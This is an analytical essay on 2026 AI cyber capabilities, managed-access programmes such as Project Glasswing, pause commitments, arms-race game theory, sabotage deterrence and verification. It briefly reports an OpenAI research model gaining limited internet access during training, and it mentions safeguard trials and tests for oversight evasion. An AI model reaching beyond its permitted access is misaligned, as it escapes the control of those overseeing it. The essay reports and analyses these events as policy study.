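Safeguards against copying and theft also weaken as more companies reach a capability. Copiers have more models to query and thieves have more companies to steal from, and either needs only one careless company to succeed. Eventually someone publishes the weights of a model with that capability, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and anyone can download it.

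## Bringing defences forward and using a lead

Delaying a rival by a few months helps only if defenders use the time. AI companies can help defenders by giving them the most capable models first. A company that is ahead can also use some of its lead by holding back its next model while its staff work on safety.

### Who gets a new model first

*Managed access* means giving a new capability to vetted defenders first, and to the public later or never. The best-documented example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security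 groups.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

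The first partners had Mythos Preview for about three months before the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed the same simulated attack once, and for six and a half months before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The June group had it for only about six weeks before the first event and about five months before the second. That group included the power and water companies, which tend to be slow to replace software.

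In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three tiers. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes its rules and a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted hacking tasks under each tier's safeguards.

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Result in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Hospitals, utilities, small security firms, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Analysing flaws and malware, responding to attacks | Safeguards blocked 46 |
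| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests as well | Blocked none; the model completed 34 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, reviewed with the US government | The fewest restrictions | No published result |

OpenAI's trusted-access programme also has tiers, but the company has argued for reaching more defenders from the start. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave qualifying defenders a hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and proposed extending access to allied democracies over time. OpenAI does not appear to have published counts of flaws found and fixed that could be compared with Glasswing's.

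### How many flaws were fixed

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic said more than 33,000 of them had been rated serious. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes a company statement that called this a likely undercount because only some partners had answered its survey. Fewer than half of those that answered said how many flaws they had patched, so outsiders cannot work out what share has been fixed.

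Better figures exist for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows that, as of 2 November, 5,087 flaws had been reported to the maintainers of 680 projects. Maintainers had released patches for 629 of them, or 12%. In May, Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 75 patches for 530 serious flaws, or 14%. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the later one includes minor flaws, but they don't suggest that maintainers are catching up.

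*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, gives a much lower count of fixed flaws from the same data. According to *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis by KIberblick, VulnCheck counted only the 217 entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which a patch has since come out.

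| Fixes counted | Compared with | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 629 patches released | 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers | 12% |
| 217 entries marked "fixed" | 7,349 entries in the public ledger | 3% |
| 217 entries marked "fixed" | 37,966 candidates, most of them unchecked | 0.6% |

The 12% is the best available measure of how maintainers are coping, since they can't repair a flaw that nobody has reported to them. It may understate their progress because many reports are recent, and a maintainer who received one on 31 October could hardly have released a patch by 2 November. The share fixed among reports at least 90 days old, the usual period before researchers publish a flaw, would be a better measure. The 12% can also overstate how well users are protected, because it includes patches that many of them have yet to install and leaves out the many flaws that Anthropic has confirmed but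 not yet had the capacity to report. A rival with a similar model could find those unreported flaws too.

VulnCheck also seems to have misread the rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600 in two months, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of its own findings and explains that it marked many of them at once in a correction.

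VulnCheck makes a stronger case about the burden on maintainers. Many are volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The company said then that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average leaves out flaws that were still unpatched. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a scanner the company introduced in October, which sends unreviewed reports to projects that opt in. This removes a bottleneck at Anthropic and leaves maintainers to check the reports. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

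Paid staff repairing their own code can work much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that it found in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic product for scanning and repairing code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. KIberblick's publisher says that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws its small project reported. It credits this to checking each report before sending it. The publisher is advertising its own work, but the explanation is plausible.

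An assessor should therefore estimate D, the date when defences are ready, separately for commercial and volunteer-run software. For volunteer-run software, another thousand reports of flaws may do less good than paying ten people to deal with the existing ones. AI can write patches too, but people still have to test them. If one patch in ten introduced a new flaw, a thousand patches would add a hundred.

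Few attackers seem to have used the flaws so far. VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had used two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. Todd cites VulnCheck's broader count, which found such evidence for 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered by AI, roughly the same rate as for flaws in general. These counts can't include attacks that nobody noticed, and a state might save its best methods for a crisis. Still, the counts suggest that defenders should first repair flaws that an attacker can reach in an important system, and leave many of the others for later.

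### Wider or narrower access

The main argument for wider access comes from Anthropic itself, which wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools, and that many other companies would have similar models within six to 12 months. Glasswing has about 200 partners and could protect everyone else only through the software they maintain. A town's water company, for example, may run old control software that no partner has looked at.

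Ee and Kraprayoon add that managed access delays the benefits of new models and makes developers' claims hard to check. They also doubt that access alone is enough. A hospital also needs tools that work with its equipment and staff who can supervise the model, and Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to fund both. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on automatic repair tools for hospitals.

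The case against wider access is that each new user is another possible leak. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

1 − 0.999^200 = 18%

With 10,000 organisations, it is almost 100%. This matters because, in trials, the model completed as many attacks under Red Team Access as it did with no safeguards, so protection depends on vetting users and monitoring what they do. Anthropic requires enrolled organisations to let it keep their data so that it can monitor them. The Defense tier is much safer to share, but its safeguards may block legitimate work.

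A leak does less harm as rivals catch up. In April 2026, a stolen Glasswing account could have given an attacker capabilities that weren't available elsewhere. The water company will still need help after an open-weight model can do the same work and attackers no longer need the account. Developers should therefore widen access as the capability lag shrinks, and prepare new users beforehand so that paperwork doesn't take up the last weeks of the lead.

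Managed access can also help the rival's defenders. When a maintainer fixes a vulnerability in Linux or Firefox, users in Beijing get the patch too. American intelligence agencies may lose a way into Chinese networks as a result, but Chinese agencies can no longer use the same vulnerability to get into American ones.

### Government access before release

An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary framework under which the US government can examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the National Security Agency and several civilian bodies are to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The order also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse to coordinate with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to find and fix flaws.

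A month's notice could make W, the date of the first warning, early enough for urgent patches but not for new control software. The notice helps only the people officials tell.

CSIS supports the 30-day limit. It recommends a compulsory review for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The review would cover 10 to 15 dangerous skills and a similar number of worrying behaviours, such as evading oversight. CSIS wants a high bar for any further delay, because a review cannot find every problem.

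In practice, the framework has been less voluntary than the order suggests. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

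Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviews have found a danger that the companies had missed, or whether any utility has patched its systems sooner because of them. This means an assessor can't credit the framework with bringing defences forward by a particular number of months. A forced withdrawal can also take a model away from defenders who are using it, a drawback that is easy to overlook.

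### What to start first

The latest safe starting date for a defence is the date it must be ready minus its lead time. In the power grid example, the rival will be able to attack in about seven months. If the operator needs 12 months to replace its control software, it should have started about five months ago. It should still start now and look for quicker measures to cover the gap.

Starting with the task that takes longest makes sense when most of that time is spent waiting. If the supplier needs nine of the 12 months to build and test the new software, the operator should order it today. During the wait, the operator's engineers can disconnect the old control systems from the internet, which takes two months.

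The advice fails if the same engineers must do both jobs. Suppose the rival already has the capability and the grid faces 100 units of risk a month. Disconnecting the systems cuts the monthly risk by 30 units and takes two months, while replacing the software cuts it by 60 units and takes 12 months.

| Order of work | Risk during the first job | Risk during the second job | Total over 14 months |
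|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect, then replace | 2 × 100 | 12 × 70 | 1,040 |
| Replace, then disconnect | 12 × 100 | 2 × 40 | 1,280 |

The quick job should come first because it removes 15 units of risk per month of work, compared with five for the long one. So a planner should place slow orders early, then give staff the work that removes the most risk per month.

CSIS wants every organisation to strengthen its defences within a few months by using frontier models to find flaws and repairing the important ones. Organisations would then use AI to watch constantly for attacks and make repairs. CSIS also wants Congress to fund this work for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, which lack the money to do it alone. Its longer-term proposals include a new research centre to collect data on breaches and a law setting out which agency does what. These may take years, so officials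 should start on them now, even though the repairs are more urgent.

Governments also have to choose whom to help first. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest looking at how many customers an organisation protects, which favours cloud companies, and how much damage its failure would cause, which favours energy, water and transport. Recovery time also matters. They point out that a grid with good fail-safes might be running again within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days.

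### Measures that help whoever arrives first

Some defences are worthwhile even if the forecast of the rival's progress is completely wrong. A hospital's backup generator helps whether China, a criminal or a storm cuts the power. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) argues that resilience could even let a country that loses the race to advanced AI do better than the winner in the long run.

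Jackson argues that AI will bring ongoing benefits and ongoing costs from accidents, misuse and disruption. The first country to get advanced AI starts to experience both before the second does. If the second country handles accidents better, it keeps more of the benefit each year. Jackson illustrates this with a graph in which the second country's costs are 5% lower.

In an invented example, AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year. The winner's costs are 95 a year, so it gains 5 a year and is 10 ahead when the runner-up starts two years later. The runner-up's costs are 5% lower, at 90.25, so it gains 9.75 a year and catches up about two years after starting. If the winner's costs were 102 and the runner-up's were still 5% lower, the winner would lose 2 a year while the runner-up gained 3.1.

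The result depends on costs being almost as large as benefits. If the winner's costs are only 20, it gains 80 a year and the runner-up gains 81, so catching up takes 160 years. Jackson acknowledges that resilience matters less when AI risk is mild. His example also leaves out what the winner might do with its lead, such as disabling the runner-up's armed forces. The example is a good argument for backups and practised repairs, but it doesn't show that losing the race would be safe.

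### Deciding the trigger beforehand

Some defences are too expensive to keep running all the time. A grid operator, for example, could run its substations by hand, but that would take many more staff. It should decide in advance what evidence would justify doing so, because in a crisis its managers will be tempted to wait for one more report.

If a step costs £1 million and would prevent £50 million of damage from an attack, it is worth taking once the chance of an attack during that period exceeds 2%. The operator then looks for an observable event that would push its estimate above that threshold, such as the signals below.

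| Signal | Step | Time the step takes |
|---|---|---|
| An American model breaks into a hardened test network | Order new control software | A year |
| A public Chinese model does so once in ten attempts | Cut off remote access to substations | Two weeks |
| An intruder gets into another operator's control system | Run the most important substations by hand | Hours |

Steps that take longer need earlier signals. OpenAI's Astra models had produced the first signal by December 2026. An operator that waited for the second signal before ordering software would be about a year late. Even the two-week step might come too late if the rival kept its model private for a month, so the operator could choose an earlier signal, such as a Chinese model getting halfway through the attack.

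Each signal needs a named person who checks it and has the authority and money to act. The action also needs an end date or a condition for stopping, or managers may refuse to start something they fear will become permanent.

### Anthropic's promise to delay

AI companies have made similar commitments about their own development. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. According to TIME, Anthropic now promises to delay development if its leaders think both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

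Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors carried on would not have helped anyone. In Anthropic's view, the least careful developers would then set the pace, and a company that had stopped would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models.

That argument is reasonable when competitors are close behind and would not stop as well. But the conditions are hard to meet, and checking whether they have been met is even harder. In mid-November Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's best model second, behind Anthropic's, so Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor may be much shorter than its lead over Moonshot. At least in TIME's account, the policy does not specify how many months' lead would count as being ahead. Anthropic's leaders judge whether both conditions are met, and they were preparing to sell shares to the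 public, so they would have had a financial reason to find that one condition had not been met.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signatories. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

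The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster, so the statement isn't good evidence of support for a pause. Its charge that Anthropic is inconsistent is stronger. Anthropic could reply that a dangerous technology is safer when careful people develop it, but every competitor can use the same reasoning. Even if a long pause by one company would fail, that doesn't explain why Anthropic could not promise a short one.

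### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company's strongest models continually test the barriers. It also describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

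The second pause lasted 11 days, about 12% of the three-month lag that Raschka measured between the best closed and open-weight models. Even counting the August pause as a complete stop, which it wasn't, the two total 25 days, or 27% of the lag. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. The delay between those dates doesn't measure how much the pauses slowed OpenAI, because it shelved the earlier model for falling short in alignment tests. The company does say its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

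These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a week or two and stay near the front. They are much weaker evidence about a six-month pause, during which staff might leave, customers might switch and investors might lose patience. OpenAI was also responding to specific failures that its engineers could work on straight away, whereas work on controlling systems more capable than people has no predictable end date.

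### Why three months cannot pay for six

Suppose the leader is three months ahead and stops completely for six months, while the rival carries on at its usual speed. The rival draws level after three months and is three months ahead when the leader starts again. More generally, let L be the lead in months and T the length of the delay. Let q be the leader's speed during the delay and s the rival's, where 1 is the usual speed of both. Then

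lead afterwards = L − (s − q) × T

| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Lead after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Usual | 3 months behind |
| Stopped | Half | Level |
| Half | Usual | Level |
| Two-thirds | Usual | 1 month ahead |

The second row could apply to a rival that depends heavily on copying the leader's models, which would then have nothing new to copy. The last row shows a better use of a short lead. A company that moves a third of its effort to safety for six months gives up only two months of progress and stays ahead.

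The leader also has to allow for error in the estimate of its lead. If its true lead is equally likely to be one, three or five months, a three-month stop has a one-in-three chance of leaving it two months behind. L has to be the lead over the nearest competitor that won't stop too. If a company is three months ahead of Moonshot but only two weeks ahead of another American developer that won't stop, it can stop for only two weeks before losing its lead.

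A complete stop in training can even reduce the warning defenders get. Suppose the leader would finish a model with a new hacking ability in January and the rival would finish one in April, giving defenders three months' warning. If the leader stops for six months and the rival doesn't slow down, the rival finishes first, in April, and defenders get no warning. If the leader had instead finished its model in January, kept it private and shown defenders what it could do, they would still have had the three months.

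## How racing, sabotage threats and agreements change the risk

Rivals watch each other and adjust their speed, whereas calculations about pausing take the rival's speed as fixed. Suppose two companies each test a new model for three months before release. One fears it is falling behind and cuts its testing to one month, and the other notices and does the same. The gap between them hasn't changed, but both now release models after a third of the testing.

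Governments can start the same process by acting on an assessment. A forecast that the rival will soon build advanced AI may persuade officials to spend more and regulate less. The rival's officials then have a reason to hurry, which brings R forward and leaves less time for defences. Beijing already sees American chip controls as a danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A Chinese planner who reads that could reasonably conclude that China must not lose.

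### How far rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to work out how far teams racing to build the first powerful AI will cut corners on safety. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone.

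A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Two teams are bitter enemies (e = 1) with µ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both take every precaution, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. But if only one team cuts its safety to 0.8, it wins 68% of the time, which raises its expected payoff to 0.8 × 0.68, or about 0.54. The other team can make the same calculation, so both keep cutting safety.

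The teams stop cutting safety when a further cut would no longer raise their expected payoff. If both are at safety level s, a cut of 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 × s to its expected payoff. It also makes disaster one percentage point more likely in the half of races that the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. A cut therefore benefits the team as long as s is above 0.5, so both teams end up at 0.5, with a 50% chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, half of what it would have been if both had taken full precautions.

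For n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the same reasoning gives

chance of disaster = 1 − µ / (e × n)

or zero if µ is at least e × n. The table also shows what the model's other formulas give for better-informed teams.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
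| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every column. So does doubling µ, because cutting corners then helps a team less relative to skill. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but not when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams are the ones that cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

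Knowledge increases the danger in this model because some teams learn that they need to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that figure, so a weak team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, so a leader that is 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk of disaster and one that is 0.6 ahead runs a 40% risk.

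This result is awkward for anyone who publishes estimates of a rival's lag. Nobody can measure µ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk each shortcut adds, but real developers can misjudge it.

### When knowing more helps

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model luck also matters, but it matters less as the parameter m, the *decisiveness* of the race, increases. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50.

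More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each shortcut adds more to the chance of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities calms rivals who discover that they are far apart and alarms those who discover that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the calming effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, openness is safer than secrecy when m, the decisiveness of the race, is below 6. In 2026 Chinese developers matched several American capabilities within months, which suggests that small leads in AI have not been decisive so far. That favours publishing measurements of capabilities, though this could change if AI research by AI began to turn small leads into large ones.

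Historical cases illustrate the model. South Africa, for example, built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. But each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals has only one case, so the cases don't test the model.

Another of their changes raises the estimated risk. Armstrong and his co-authors count only the winner's precautions, but a company that comes second may also run dangerous experiments. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, the risk in the original 50% case rises to 75%, because each team bears only half the effect of its own carelessness and so takes less care.

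*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when a state that is behind in a race will use a risky technology. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is far behind, that state won't use the technology unless it catches up. But a bitter rival that is fairly close behind will cut corners on safety, and the risk to both states falls if it catches up. Chip controls that keep a hostile rival a few months behind could therefore make it more reckless, even as they delay it.

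There is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they increased the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

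The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% made about as many unsafe choices as those facing 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. A later, exploratory analysis found that the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were ahead also seemed to take fewer risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. These findings need to be confirmed in a new experiment. The players also risked only their own winnings, while an AI disaster could hurt both sides.

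### The payoffs from racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) ask whether racing serves a country's own interests. They consider two countries that each either race or hold back, and they give each outcome a score. They start with the scores a supporter of racing might give, then revise them in three steps.

| Outcome for one country | Supporter's view | A race is more dangerous | Winning is worth less | Cooperation is worth more |
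|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the supporter's view, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. But if both countries follow this logic, they are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each scores 2 although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

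Much of the paper describes how a race could end in catastrophe, through loss of control, misuse or nuclear war. These arguments lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1, but each country's best choice stays the same, because holding back while the rival races scores 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 3. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing now scores the same as holding back if the rival holds back, and still scores higher if the rival races, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race.

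The conclusion therefore depends on the 5 in the last column. Each country now does best by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or races. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. The scores are meant only to rank the outcomes, but if we treat them as real quantities, a country should hold back when it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, the chance would have to be more than two in three.

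The case for racing also depends on the order of the bottom two scores. If a mutual race would probably end in human extinction, it could be worse than living under a rival's domination. The score for "both race" would then fall below 0, and racing would be a mistake even against a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge this possibility but don't include it in their scores.

Their better argument, which needs neither change, is that one country's choice can influence the other's. Suppose the rival is 90% likely to race if this country races, but only 20% likely if this country visibly holds back. Even with the supporter's scores, racing then has an expected score of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2, while holding back has 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If the rival is still 40% likely to race after seeing restraint, the expected score for holding back falls to 1.8 and racing is better. The decision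 therefore depends on how strongly the rival responds, which neither government can easily test.

Whether China is racing at all is also disputed. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues saw no clear public sign that Beijing was trying to reach superintelligence first. They also cited American sales of H200 chips to China as evidence that Washington was not racing consistently. But public behaviour is weak evidence about a secret programme, and the United States tightened its chip controls the next month. Even so, officials who assume that China is racing may help to cause a race.

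### The case for racing

The best argument for racing is that a leader has time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it for safety work. Washington could also use its strength to negotiate international safety rules. The Armstrong model partly supports him, because its leader takes far more care when 0.6 ahead than when 0.1 ahead. Safety researchers also need advanced models to study, and may need to use them in the research.

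The argument for racing is stronger if the rival is careless and will race whatever anyone else does. Racing is then the better reply in all four columns of the table, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country in that position should hold back. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps makes a different case, that faster development could bring clarity and stabilise the strategic balance.

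But a lead helps only if the leader uses it to work on safety. Companies have so far paused for only days or weeks, and Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also point out that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China will let the United States build superintelligence first. A lead long enough to give American engineers time to be careful would also alarm Beijing the most.

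A country also has options besides racing and holding back. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put resilience and avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race or slowing progress.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rival countries' fear of each other to deter them from building superintelligence. They argue that a country close to building it would threaten its rivals, because it could dominate them if it controlled the system, and the system might endanger everyone if it didn't. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would not start. They call the result *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual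 assured destruction.

The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would read developers' messages, and hackers or insiders would then secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail. If that didn't work, the attackers could openly hack cooling systems and power plants to disable them, and then bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this threat already exists, because nobody can defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long.

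To see how reliable the threat must be, let B be what a successful bid for dominance is worth to a government, L what it loses if sabotage stops the bid, and q the chance of being stopped. The threat deters the government if

q > B / (B + L)

If a government would gain as much from dominance as it would lose if its project were sabotaged, a chance of successful sabotage just above 50% is enough to deter it. If dominance is worth nine times as much as the project, the chance has to exceed 90%. So the threat must be most reliable when dominance is worth the most, which is the case MAIM is meant for.

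Hendrycks and colleagues list several conditions for keeping this arrangement stable. Each side must know that the other is ready to act, and both must understand the steps of escalation. Neither should fortify its data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. Data centres should be far from cities, and inspections should help each side tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary AI service. Governments would also have to keep large numbers of chips away from regimes and groups that might ignore the threat.

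*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, disputes that the threat of sabotage is believable. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. Satellite photographs can reveal a site the size of Horinger, but they can't show whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that most of the sabotage could be done by hacking and that inspections could fill the gaps in intelligence. But a government planning a bid for dominance has strong reasons to refuse inspections or hide the project elsewhere.

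It is also unclear where the red line should be. The obvious candidate is fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider a likely route to a monopoly. But Rendall and colleagues say AI agents already do a crucial part of the engineering, so full automation may arrive gradually. Two governments might disagree about whether a laboratory with 80% of its research automated had crossed the line. They could agree on a limit that is easier to measure, such as the size of a training run, but they would have to do so before a crisis.

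Escalation is the most serious danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI may make laboratories much harder to hack, which would leave missiles as the only credible threat. A government that wrongly believed its rival was about to succeed might then fire on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. Both writers accept that an unrestrained race could lead to nuclear war too, and don't claim to know whether racing or threatening sabotage is more dangerous. They also expect any deterrence to be temporary, because better algorithms will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary.

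MAIM might delay a bid for dominance, but an assessor shouldn't rely on it to prevent one. It offers even less protection against fixed capabilities. Governments are unlikely to bomb a data centre because a model there has become good at finding software flaws, so power grid operators would still need to patch their software.

### When a state might attack first

The bargaining theory of war explains when a government would carry out such a threat. Political scientists such as James Fearon argue that because war harms both sides, there should be some deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, which would do 10 worth of damage to each side. Fighting is then worth 40 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 40.

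Now suppose that one state will soon have AI that raises its chance of winning to 90%. Fighting would then be worth 80 to that state and nothing to the other, so the weaker state could expect at most 20 from any later deal. It can get 40 by fighting now. The rising state would willingly promise it 45 to avoid a war, but nothing would force the rising state to keep that promise once it was stronger. This is a *commitment problem*, and it can cause a war even if neither side has misjudged the other's strength.

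In this model, a *preventive attack* makes sense if the shift in power is larger than the combined damage war would do to both states. Here the shift is 40 and the combined damage is 20. If both states have nuclear weapons and the damage to each would be 60, the combined damage is 120 and an attack no longer makes sense.

Nobody can be sure that AI will shift power this much. Suppose war costs each side 10, which leaves the declining state with an expected 40 from fighting. It expects to get 50 from a deal if the shift doesn't happen and 10 if it does. Waiting is then worth less than fighting once it thinks the chance of a shift is above 25%. A president who boasts that AI will bring dominance may push a rival's estimate above 25% without changing the technology.

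Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either power would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack may fail to destroy the rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless, and cite a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in support. But the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also start a war that neither side had planned as an attack on AI.

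The chance of a preventive attack seems low while AI's military value is uncertain, but that chance could rise quickly. A leading country can reduce its rival's fear by limiting what it could do with its lead, but the rival has to be able to check those limits to find them convincing.

### What an agreement would have to verify

An agreement to slow down or test dangerous systems could address the commitment problem if each side could detect cheating in time to respond. The table lists promises the two sides might make.

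| Promise | Possible check | What might escape it |
|---|---|---|
| No undeclared large data centres | Satellite photographs, power use, records of chip sales | Work spread over many small sites |
| Declared chips stay where they are | Tamper-evident cameras, chips that report their location | Chips without the location feature |
| No forbidden training runs | Inspection of code and commands inside the data centre | Training disguised as ordinary work |
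| Dangerous models pass safety tests | Joint or independent testing | Versions that the developer never submits |

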